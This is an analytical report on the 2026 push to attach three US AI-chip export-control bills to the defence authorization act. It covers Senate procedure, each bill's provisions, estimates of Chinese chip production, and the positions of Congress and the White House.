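A manager's amendment is a package of agreed changes, often hundreds, that the senators in charge of a bill put together after the committee has finished, so that the Senate does not have to debate each one. Those senators are normally the committee's chairman and its senior member from the other party. On 14 July, several news outlets reported that the package would contain the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Senator Jim Banks's office announced the same day that he had "secured the inclusion" of his bill in the NDAA.

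That wording overstated the facts. The Senate had not adopted the manager's amendment and could not until it took up the NDAA. On the afternoon of the announcement, Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Republicans needed some Democratic votes to reach the 60 required, so the NDAA stalled, along with the chip bills.

Still, getting into the package was a step forward. It meant that the people managing the bill were willing to take the measure, and the news report that Banks' office reposted described it as a sign of broad support among senior senators and the leadership. But a vote for the package doesn't show how much support each part has, because a senator who votes for it may not have an opinion on AI chips.

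Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accepted that the NDAA was a domestic American bill but objected to "inserting negative content about China" into it (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Little changed over the summer. On 23 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference to press Republicans for votes on the chip bills, although their own party had blocked debate on the NDAA, which would carry the measures. By then the NDAA was not expected to move until after the November elections, according to Roll Call. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the NDAA that the full House had passed with the version approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee,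 because the full Senate had not yet passed its own.

The NDAA can still pass if the Senate bill stalls. In several recent years the Senate did not pass its own version, but the leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated a final text that both chambers passed. The manager's amendment has no formal standing in that situation. Negotiators can use it as a guide to what senators want, but they can leave out anything in it.

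### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Advanced chips have reached China through third countries despite the export rules, and the Trump administration has tried to stop this trade in Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. A stricter licence requirement does not stop a buyer in, say, Malaysia from reselling a chip obtained legally. Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar one in March by 42 votes to 0.

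Huizenga's June draft, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the most detail on how the scheme would work. The Commerce Department would study the available methods and report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law. It would propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. After that, advanced AI chips could be exported only with a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The requirement would also cover exports to friendly countries, because smugglers buy chips there.

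The draft allows mechanisms other than a tracking device. An inspector could visit the data centre and count the chips, or an American company that keeps continuous control of them could attest that they are all there. The draft also lists a software method, in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in the city within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 300 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

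Companies might have to tell BIS when a check failed or they found evidence of tampering. The Huizenga draft leaves this to the final regulations, whereas Roll Call reports that Cotton's bill requires notification. BIS could also keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it.

The draft has several limits that seem designed to reassure chipmakers. It does not direct Commerce to require a remote "kill switch", software that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the hardware. It exempts chips that are not meant for AI data centres. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies while enough uncontrolled foreign chips were available, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Commerce also has some room to weaken the requirements from the start, because they apply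 only so far as they fit the recommendations in the department's own report.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to stop China from buying chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, Japan or another allied country when it cannot buy them in the United States. Ricketts introduced the Senate bill with Schumer, Kim and Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican.

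Baumgartner's draft, also published by the U.S. House of Representatives, sets up two kinds of control. The first covers "chokepoint" equipment, which no country of concern can match with comparable equipment made in large volumes. American and allied governments would by default refuse licences to send this equipment anywhere in China, except to existing factories owned by companies from outside the countries of concern. The second covers particular Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Governments would by default refuse licences to send these factories a much wider range of goods, and foreign engineers would need a licence to service their machines.

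The draft gives allies a deadline to join in:

- American officials would start negotiating as soon as the bill became law.
- Within 90 days they would identify the chokepoint equipment and the Chinese factories.
- Within 120 days they would report to Congress on the negotiations.
- Within 240 days they would either certify that every allied supplier had adopted equivalent controls or list the countries that had not. Commerce could extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.

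Commerce would then have to apply American controls directly to equipment from any country on the list. It could do this because modern chipmaking machines contain American parts and technology. The draft covers foreign-made goods with any American content, and it suggests restricting the supply of essential components as another way to force compliance. If an ally later adopted its own controls, Commerce could lift the American ones. The scheme would expire after five years.

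The Dutch company ASML, which makes the deep ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, would be the most prominent target. The Dutch government has objected to the bill on ASML's behalf, according to Roll Call. The MATCH Act is the most diplomatically difficult of the three bills because it would subject allies to American regulation if they do not change their own laws within eight months.

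### Why the three bills were joined

A Chinese company can get advanced chips by buying them under an American licence, buying smuggled ones or buying them from a Chinese factory. Each of the three bills deals with one of these routes, Rocco argues in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that endorsed all three bills. The group is particularly concerned about chipmaking equipment because it thinks a large Chinese chip industry could cancel out the benefit of withholding American chips.

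The AI OVERWATCH Act depends to some extent on the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which depend less on it. If it cut legal sales, smuggling would become more profitable and Chinese buyers would have more reason to order from Huawei. The Chip Security Act addresses the first side effect and the MATCH Act addresses the second. Tracing smuggled chips and restricting equipment would be useful even if BIS kept licensing H200s.

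There were also practical reasons to package the three bills together. Cotton and Ricketts, the lead Senate sponsors of the other two bills, had both cosponsored S. 4456. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills, which fell to the same Senate committee, so their sponsors faced the same obstacle. But the bills remained separate measures inside the package, so negotiators could drop one and keep the others.

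### Why the Banking chairman's consent was needed

Senate rules give the Banking Committee jurisdiction over export controls, which Congress once treated mainly as a question of trade. The committee still regards the subject as its own, and it held a hearing on the oversight of export controls, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Although the drafts by Mast, Huizenga and Baumgartner are amendments to a defence bill, they all name Senate Banking as a committee that would receive the government's reports on chip controls.

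The Armed Services Committee is responsible for the NDAA. Roll Call reported that its chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, had agreed to put Cotton's bill in the manager's amendment. By long custom, though, the NDAA's managers ask the leaders of another committee before including something in that committee's field. For the chip bills, those leaders were Scott and Warren. Warren was a cosponsor, so the decision depended on Scott.

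Scott had no formal veto, since the Senate can add almost anything to an NDAA by majority vote if it first agrees to hold the vote. But his objection could greatly reduce a provision's chances. Senators usually adopt a manager's amendment by unanimous consent, which any one of them can refuse. His objection could also matter in the final negotiations, when the Armed Services leaders ask the other committees to approve provisions in their areas. Wicker had his own reason to respect it, because he would expect other chairmen to keep military matters out of their bills unless he agreed.

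Scott himself had benefited from this arrangement. In December 2025 the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) listed several committee measures in that year's final NDAA, including his own Protect Our Bases Act (on foreign purchases of land near military sites), an extension of the Defense Production Act, and the FIGHT China Act (on American investment). He plainly had no objection in principle to using a defence bill for economic measures against China.

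In the House, Mast could easily get the same kind of approval, because he chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. His difficulty was getting the bill to the floor. Banks had a place in the package that Wicker was preparing for the Senate floor, but his bill needed the approval of another committee's chairman.

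## The case made by the bill's backers

Backers of the AI OVERWATCH Act argue that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, that Chinese chipmakers cannot supply enough of it, and that American companies should not make up the difference. They also argue that chips sold to Chinese firms end up helping China's military and that American buyers need those chips. They say only a statute can stop a president from changing the policy overnight. Republicans such as Mast, Moolenaar, Banks and Cotton backed the bill, as did Democrats such as Meeks and Warren, who trusted the administration much less.

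David Feith, who served on Trump's National Security Council until 2025, gave the fullest version of the case in June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*). Many of the numbers come from Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. FDD Action quoted his estimates when it endorsed the House and Senate bills.

### Computing power as China's bottleneck

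A week after Trump approved H200 sales, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. That leaves hardware as the one large American advantage. This advantage is growing because the computing power needed to train a leading model has increased by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018.

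Chinese executives have said much the same. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. FDD Action's *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026) quotes Lin Junyang, who helps lead Alibaba's AI work, as saying in January that the American advantage might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. But executives who want to buy Nvidia chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

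RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that benchmarks don't measure the main effect of computing power. It accepts that DeepSeek narrowed the gap on benchmarks while the United States had roughly ten times China's computing capacity. But if AI systems work like remote employees, computing power determines how many of them a country can employ in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. On this view, China could match the best American model and still get much less work out of it because it has less computing power.

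Even supporters of export controls don't expect them to keep China out of the AI race, so the realistic argument is that controls give the United States more time. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and attributes DeepSeek's success partly to failures in how the United States carried out earlier controls.

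### How far behind Chinese chips are

McGuire compared the best chips on the public roadmaps of Nvidia and Huawei by total processing performance. In late 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. According to Huawei's roadmap, its 2026 chips would be less powerful than the one it was already selling.

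Huawei could try to make up for weaker chips by making more of them, so McGuire also estimated total output. In his median case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His high case doubled all three numbers. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would increase production by half each year. Even in the high case, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

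Newer figures from Epoch AI, a research group, suggest that McGuire underestimated Huawei's production but was right about the overall gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the number in McGuire's high case, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips have the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which are similar to H200s but have slower memory. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of American output.

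Huawei's share may fall before it rises. The company is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and much of its recent production has used foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

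Epoch AI also expects a gap of about seventeen times between individual chips in 2027. That date depends on Nvidia keeping to its schedule, and the denser systems using its Rubin Ultra chip have reportedly slipped to 2028.

These comparisons use peak arithmetic speed, but running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. Good engineering could therefore narrow the gap in practice, but Epoch AI has not seen enough evidence to conclude that the gap would close.

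The controls may also help Huawei. Chinese laboratories that cannot buy Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and as they do, they find faults in its software and help fix them. For now the software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum makes the most optimistic forecast for China, predicting that its AI processors will stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. Futurum notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from these chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. But rising revenue is weak evidence of independence when the chips contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI calculates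 that even if China's memory industry grows very quickly, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### What three million H200s would add

Backers most often quote McGuire's estimate that three million H200s, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. McGuire used his high case for Huawei to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough to build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when McGuire wrote, xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

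McGuire's figure of three million chips was an assumption about sales, made a month before the H200 rule limited them. That many would far exceed the rule's 50 percent cap. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to one million chips, close to Khawam's figure of nearly 900,000.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a million H200s would still be about four times what China could manufacture in 2026, adjusted for computing power. Epoch AI has a higher estimate of Huawei's production, 880,000 H100-equivalents, which a million H200s would only slightly exceed. The two groups disagree about how much China can produce, and Epoch AI also includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

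Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. That implies China had roughly two million in all, and a million H200s would increase that total by half.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued soon after Trump's decision that volume mattered most, and that a few hundred thousand chips would make a modest difference. The Institute for Progress expected that, without restrictions, China would buy more than two million within a year, reducing the American lead in installed computing power from over ten times to between 1.2 and five times.

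Much of the protection for that lead therefore comes from the cap, which exists only in the H200 rule. Neither the certifications in S. 4456 nor those in Banks' July summary include a numerical limit, so BIS could raise the cap after the bill became law. The estimates also support a stricter bill than the one before Congress. McGuire favours prohibiting all AI chip exports to China, according to Khawam, whereas every version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would let BIS keep licensing H200s.

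### Chips and the Chinese military

Mast made the military argument in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), accusing Nvidia of wanting to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent".

The best evidence comes from the purchasing notices of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the previous three years for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found two ways American chips help the PLA.

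American-designed chips could help the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in two ways. The PLA could use the chips itself. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. The PLA could also use commercial AI models trained on the chips. Its units have asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and many of the models the military wants, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. PLA requests included a DeepSeek model for translation and flight path analysis and another to help command a group of unmanned vehicles.

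*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate intelligence company WireScreen, draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name specific chips. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, more than any other model. The controls caused failed tenders and shortages but did not cut off supply. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew about the purchases.

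Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". These claims have some support. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot measure how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the notices they read require Chinese technology. Bresnick (2026) also accepts in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that several military uses of AI, particularly in computer vision, don't need advanced chips.

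Nvidia's reply works better against the argument that the military will get the chips directly. A laboratory that wants sixteen chips can probably get them from a smuggler whatever BIS decides about licences. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of chips, which commercial laboratories lack. Once DeepSeek or Alibaba has trained a better model, the PLA can adopt it without buying any American hardware itself. The backers' case for limiting sales to Alibaba is therefore strong even if Alibaba never passes any chips to the military.

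### American buyers first

FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) argues that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce chips. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Nvidia could barely meet American demand. Memory has since become a particular problem. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of its next flagship chip because memory is expensive and in short supply. H200s also need high-bandwidth memory, so making them for China could reduce the supply of newer chips for American buyers, even if those buyers no longer want H200s.

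Protecting American customers is the part of the backers' case where the bill would add least. The H200 rule already requires exporters to certify that these customers will not lose out. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office acknowledged that the rule had incorporated the core principles of his earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act. The new bill would also require BIS to certify to Congress that American customers will not lose out.

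### Why backers want a statute

The administration reversed itself on the H20 and H200 in 2025, so backers had reason to doubt that it would keep blocking Blackwell sales. It had turned down the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, but it could reverse that decision too.

Feith described a less visible gap in the controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. From 2022, American controls covered these subsidiaries as well as buyers in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved those restrictions into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it, which apparently left Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore free to buy Blackwells. BIS did not state in guidance until 31 May 2026 that these sales needed a licence. S. 4456 and Mast's June amendment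 would put the licence requirement into law for any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

A statute would also make controls harder to trade away. In 2025 Commerce briefly extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. The administration shelved the change after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to Feith. If Congress enacted a ban, a president could tell Chinese negotiators that he had no power to lift it.

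The best argument against this is Khawam's, that a ban reflects one view of the threat at one time, and congressional inertia can keep it in force long after the reasons for it have gone. He would prefer that Congress review exports of the strongest chips too, as it does arms sales, so that an administration could quietly withdraw a licence that Congress disliked. He concedes that this works only if the administration accepts congressional oversight, which the bill's drafters probably felt they could not assume.

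The 18-month term in the July version would partly meet his objection but weaken the backers' argument. If that is the length of the ban itself, and the defence bill became law in December 2026, the ban would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. The January text, by contrast, locked the chip definitions for most of Trump's remaining term, as Khawam points out.

### Trump's policy made law, or a check on Trump

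Banks presented the bill as support for the president, saying in July that it would "reinforce President Trump's policy". Warren saw it as a way to restrain an administration she considered corrupt. At the June hearing she said that Trump appeared to be "giving policy handouts to the highest bidder" (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). In December she asked why "our government" had let Huang put national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

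Each description fits part of the bill. For Blackwells, it would turn an existing refusal into a legal ban, as Banks said. For H200s, S. 4456 would cancel licences that Trump's policy had made possible, freeze new ones and require certifications that BIS might be unable to sign. That is much closer to Warren's account. At the June hearing, Warren went further and said the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China, which is true of Blackwells but not of H200s.

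Mast took a middle position. His committee promoted the bill as writing the H200 rule's security requirements into law, and he directed his anger at Nvidia rather than at the president, who had approved the sales. Meeks, who wanted H200s banned too, accepted the bill as a partial measure.

In January FDD Action praised the House bill for letting Congress review licences and block them. By April, when the Senate bill, S. 4456, had dropped the joint resolution for blocking licences, the group was praising "additional oversight". American Compass, a conservative think tank, called the House bill "how America First policy looks", according to Khawam. That endorsement was useful to Republicans who did not want to appear to oppose Trump.

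Banks also claimed public support, saying on 5 December that over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. Support for strict limits on such sales was slightly lower in the survey he cited, at 57 percent, with 36 percent opposed, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). In the same survey, 64 percent wanted semiconductor trade policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI.

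## The White House position

By early December 2026 the Trump administration had apparently not issued a formal position on the AI OVERWATCH Act or threatened to veto a bill containing it. Individual officials had commented on the bill or on chip exports in general, but their remarks did not form a single position. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the bill in January as a limit on the president's power. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that Congress did not need to legislate. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H200 rule. Trump, whose approval of H200 sales had prompted the bill, had not publicly backed the chip provisions.

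### David Sacks and presidential authority

In July 2025, before the bill existed, Sacks opposed selling China the best and latest chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). But he considered the H20 "deprecated" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei. In a television interview that October, he said, "I consider myself to be a China hawk" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*).

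Sacks's best-known comment on the bill was "Correct", his reply when he shared a social media post that described it as an assault on presidential authority, as Khawam recounts. His objection was therefore to Congress having a say, whichever chip was involved. He was already criticising the bill before the January markup, when it did not yet ban Blackwells. The committee then added that ban, which matches what he had said in 2025 about the best chips, although he might still have objected to putting it in a statute.

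The committee was not persuaded. One source told Reuters that a media campaign against the bill the week before had improved its chances. Meanwhile, other parts of the administration were helping Mast with the text. According to Axios, Mast said this "technical assistance" led to the clause that lets the executive branch add countries of concern. That clause, which gave officials slightly more discretion, seems to be the only change publicly traced to the administration. The assistance was not an endorsement, since departments often help with the wording of bills they dislike.

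Sacks had been more effective in 2025, against the GAIN AI Act. Banks also led that bill, and it too was in Wicker's manager's amendment. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, and the administration worried that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed it anyway. Negotiators removed it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, Khawam writes.

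Sacks had left his post by June 2026. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* described him as the former AI czar a month before the AI OVERWATCH Act was added to the new manager's amendment.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Sacks also made the main argument for selling chips at all, that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American hardware. A Chinese lab that buys Nvidia chips writes its code for Nvidia's software, so moving to Huawei later would be slow and expensive. Huawei loses the sale and the customer's help with its software. Nvidia earns money for research, and Washington can still cut off supply at a bad moment for China.

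The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* concluded that a congressional veto would help Beijing steer companies away from foreign chips. Beijing had responded to earlier restrictions by continuing to back domestic chips, and its regulators had discouraged companies from buying foreign ones.

But the same behaviour suggests that China does not intend to become dependent on American chips. Beijing told companies not to buy H20s after Trump allowed the sales again in 2025, and told them to pause their orders when he approved the H200. It later gave some large companies conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. Khawam quotes Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". In the second quarter of 2026, H200 sales in China brought in less than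 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Roll Call reported. Sales on that scale are too small to make China dependent, but they are also too small to do much for Chinese AI, which weakens the case for the bill.

Some analysts think Beijing was only holding out for better terms, so sales could still grow. In that case, Huawei's production matters more than Chinese intentions. McGuire and Epoch AI estimate that a shortage of manufacturing capacity or memory limits Huawei's output. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a Chinese company that buys H200s frees up Huawei chips for someone else. Huawei sells just as many chips, and China has more computing power. This seems to be the stronger reply for the next few years, though it would weaken if Huawei's output grew enough that Huawei needed those customers.

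In June Sacks argued against heavy regulation of American AI companies, saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". A lead that short also makes it riskier to sell China a large amount of computing power.

The dependence argument is stronger against the ban than against the review of H200 licences. S. 4456 and Mast's June amendment would bar nearly all newer data-centre chips but leave the H200 legal, and it would become steadily less useful. By 2028, Chinese developers choosing between a new Huawei chip and an American design from before 2026 might well choose Huawei. The July version's 18-month term would reduce this problem if the ban itself expires.

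### Export licences as a bargaining tool

Earlier administrations generally held that national security controls were not up for negotiation. The Trump administration, in Khawam's account, has treated them as a flexible instrument of trade policy. A president who can approve or refuse chip exports has leverage over Beijing. A statutory ban on Blackwells would remove part of that leverage, and the 30-day wait would make it hard for him to promise H200 licences at a summit, since Congress would still have to receive the papers. The freeze in the earlier texts would be worse for him, because it would cancel licences he had already allowed.

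Trump has connected chip exports with his diplomacy with Xi. He told Xi about the H200 decision before announcing it in December 2025. They met again when Xi came to Washington in September 2026, and another meeting was planned for November at the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies in China. According to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lutnick was due to travel to the summit on Air Force One. There is no public evidence that Xi asked Trump to stop the bill or that Trump offered to.

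Democrats attacked the whole approach during the September visit. Roll Call quoted Schumer calling Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren wanted export policy set in law, not in talks that included technology executives. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that the same Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technologies go abroad. He said Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Desai did not address the bills in the statement Roll Call quoted.

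The results of the bargaining are unclear. Trump's announcement of the H200 decision mentioned no Chinese concession. Feith's example of the blacklist rule, which Commerce shelved after Beijing threatened to retaliate, suggests that China can use negotiable controls to its advantage. But a private concession would not appear in a public announcement, and a truce that avoids Chinese retaliation has some value.

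The dependence and bargaining arguments also conflict with each other. Chinese companies will build on American chips only if they expect to keep getting them. Every time Washington threatens to stop sales, or trades them for something else, it gives those companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Khawam writes that Beijing hesitated partly because it did not want to rely more on a supply chain that Washington had shown it would use as a weapon. An administration could pursue either aim consistently, but it is hard to see how it could pursue both with the same chips.

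### Is Congress too slow and too public?

Licensing decisions are detailed and often urgent. BIS officials compare technical specifications, look into buyers and consult intelligence. Most members of Congress have neither the time nor the expertise for this. A review would also show two committees the buyer's name and the size of the order, and a leak could embarrass a customer or turn a routine sale into a diplomatic dispute. Khawam, who broadly defends the bill, accepts that Congress gave export licensing to the executive branch for practical reasons like these.

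However, the bill would not require Congress to decide each case, and the 30-day wait is short for this trade. The government granted H200 licences in May 2026, about five months after Trump approved the sales. A 30-day review would have lengthened that delay but would hardly have been its main cause. The 60-day summer period would be harder to justify to a customer.

The president can waive congressional review of arms sales if an ally urgently needs weapons. The chip bill has no such waiver, but an emergency that would require one is unlikely. Khawam cannot think of a plausible reason why the United States would need to rush advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

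Backers want the publicity. Khawam points out that the notice requirement for arms sales lets journalists and voters argue about a sale before the government has made up its mind. An administration may find it harder to back away from a sale once the dispute is public, but the executive already faces that difficulty with major weapons.

Some opponents claimed that the bill unconstitutionally intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs under Article II. This is the weakest part of the case against it. Article I gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and the president's authority to license chips comes from laws that Congress passed. Congress has enacted four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949. Sacks was right that the bill would limit the president, but Congress can properly attach conditions to a power it has delegated.

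### Lutnick, Bessent and enforcement

The Commerce Department would have to write the certifications, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said little in public about the bill. In February 2026 he told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms of its H200 licences. He was defending the administration's rule, and his remark implied that Commerce could impose strict conditions without new legislation.

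On Fox News on 15 November, Bessent voiced the clearest opposition from a member of the cabinet to the package of chip measures, including the one on chipmaking equipment. "We have all the rules we need," he said. "We just need them enforced." He spoke three days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, when Bloomberg was reporting that Congress could pass the legislation within weeks, according to Stanciuc.

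Bessent's view has considerable merit when applied to smuggling. Existing rules already prohibited diverting Blackwells to China, and another prohibition would not by itself lead to anyone being caught. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) similarly urged lawmakers to pass a defence bill that would not harm the American AI chip industry.

Bessent was asking Congress to rely on the department that many lawmakers blamed for weak enforcement. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that the United States could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of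 knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit. McGuire's objection to the H200 rule goes further, since he thinks no set of conditions on permitted sales could be both workable and safe.

Bessent's answer also did not address the main purpose of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Even perfect enforcement of the current rules would not stop a president from loosening them, as Trump did for the H200.

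The White House then made it harder to argue that Congress could trust Commerce. Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. Three people familiar with the talks said the White House had at first told him not to attend, according to EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel him to testify. Late on 1 December, an unnamed White House official told Politico that Lutnick "will agree to a rescheduled hearing", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026) gave the new date as 17 December. These remarks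 were about the hearing and do not show what the White House thought of the bill.

### The formal statements on the defence bill

The White House usually puts its view of a bill on record by issuing a Statement of Administration Policy before a vote. A veto threat normally appears in that statement, often as a warning that the president's advisers would recommend a veto.

The Office of Management and Budget's eight-page *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) on the House NDAA is dated 21 July, the day before the House passed the bill. It neither mentions chip exports nor threatens a veto. This reveals little about the White House's position on the AI OVERWATCH Act, because the House bill very probably did not contain it. The White House does not appear to have issued a similar statement on the Senate's version, which was the relevant one.

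The July statement gives some idea of how the administration might object to the chip bill. In it, the administration "strongly objects" to a provision that would make the Pentagon send Congress plans 60 days before changing a regional military command, because this would restrict the president and raise constitutional questions. The chip bill similarly requires notice followed by a wait. The constitutional argument would be weaker against that bill, since the president commands the armed forces but Congress regulates foreign trade.

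The administration also thanked the House for provisions that wrote Trump's own actions into law. The Trump Administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) had praised the previous NDAA for the same reason. It strongly supported the final text in December 2025, after negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act. Banks' description of his bill as reinforcing Trump's policy suited this preference. The July version's shorter ban and milder certifications may also have been meant to appeal to the White House, but no one has said publicly that it asked for them.

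### What a veto would cost

In early December, lawmakers said they were waiting for Trump. Negotiators had not published the final text, so he could still ask them to change or remove the chip provisions.

Once the text was final, Trump could block the provisions only by vetoing the whole defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026) that Trump wanted more defence spending and continued funding for the Iran war, so he would "have to sign" almost anything in the bill. West slightly overstates this, because the defence bill authorises programmes while separate spending bills provide most of the money. But a veto would still reject much of what Trump had asked for. The House version authorised all 18 ships in his budget request and $1 billion towards a new class of battleship, and it completed the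 renaming of the Defense Department as the Department of War.

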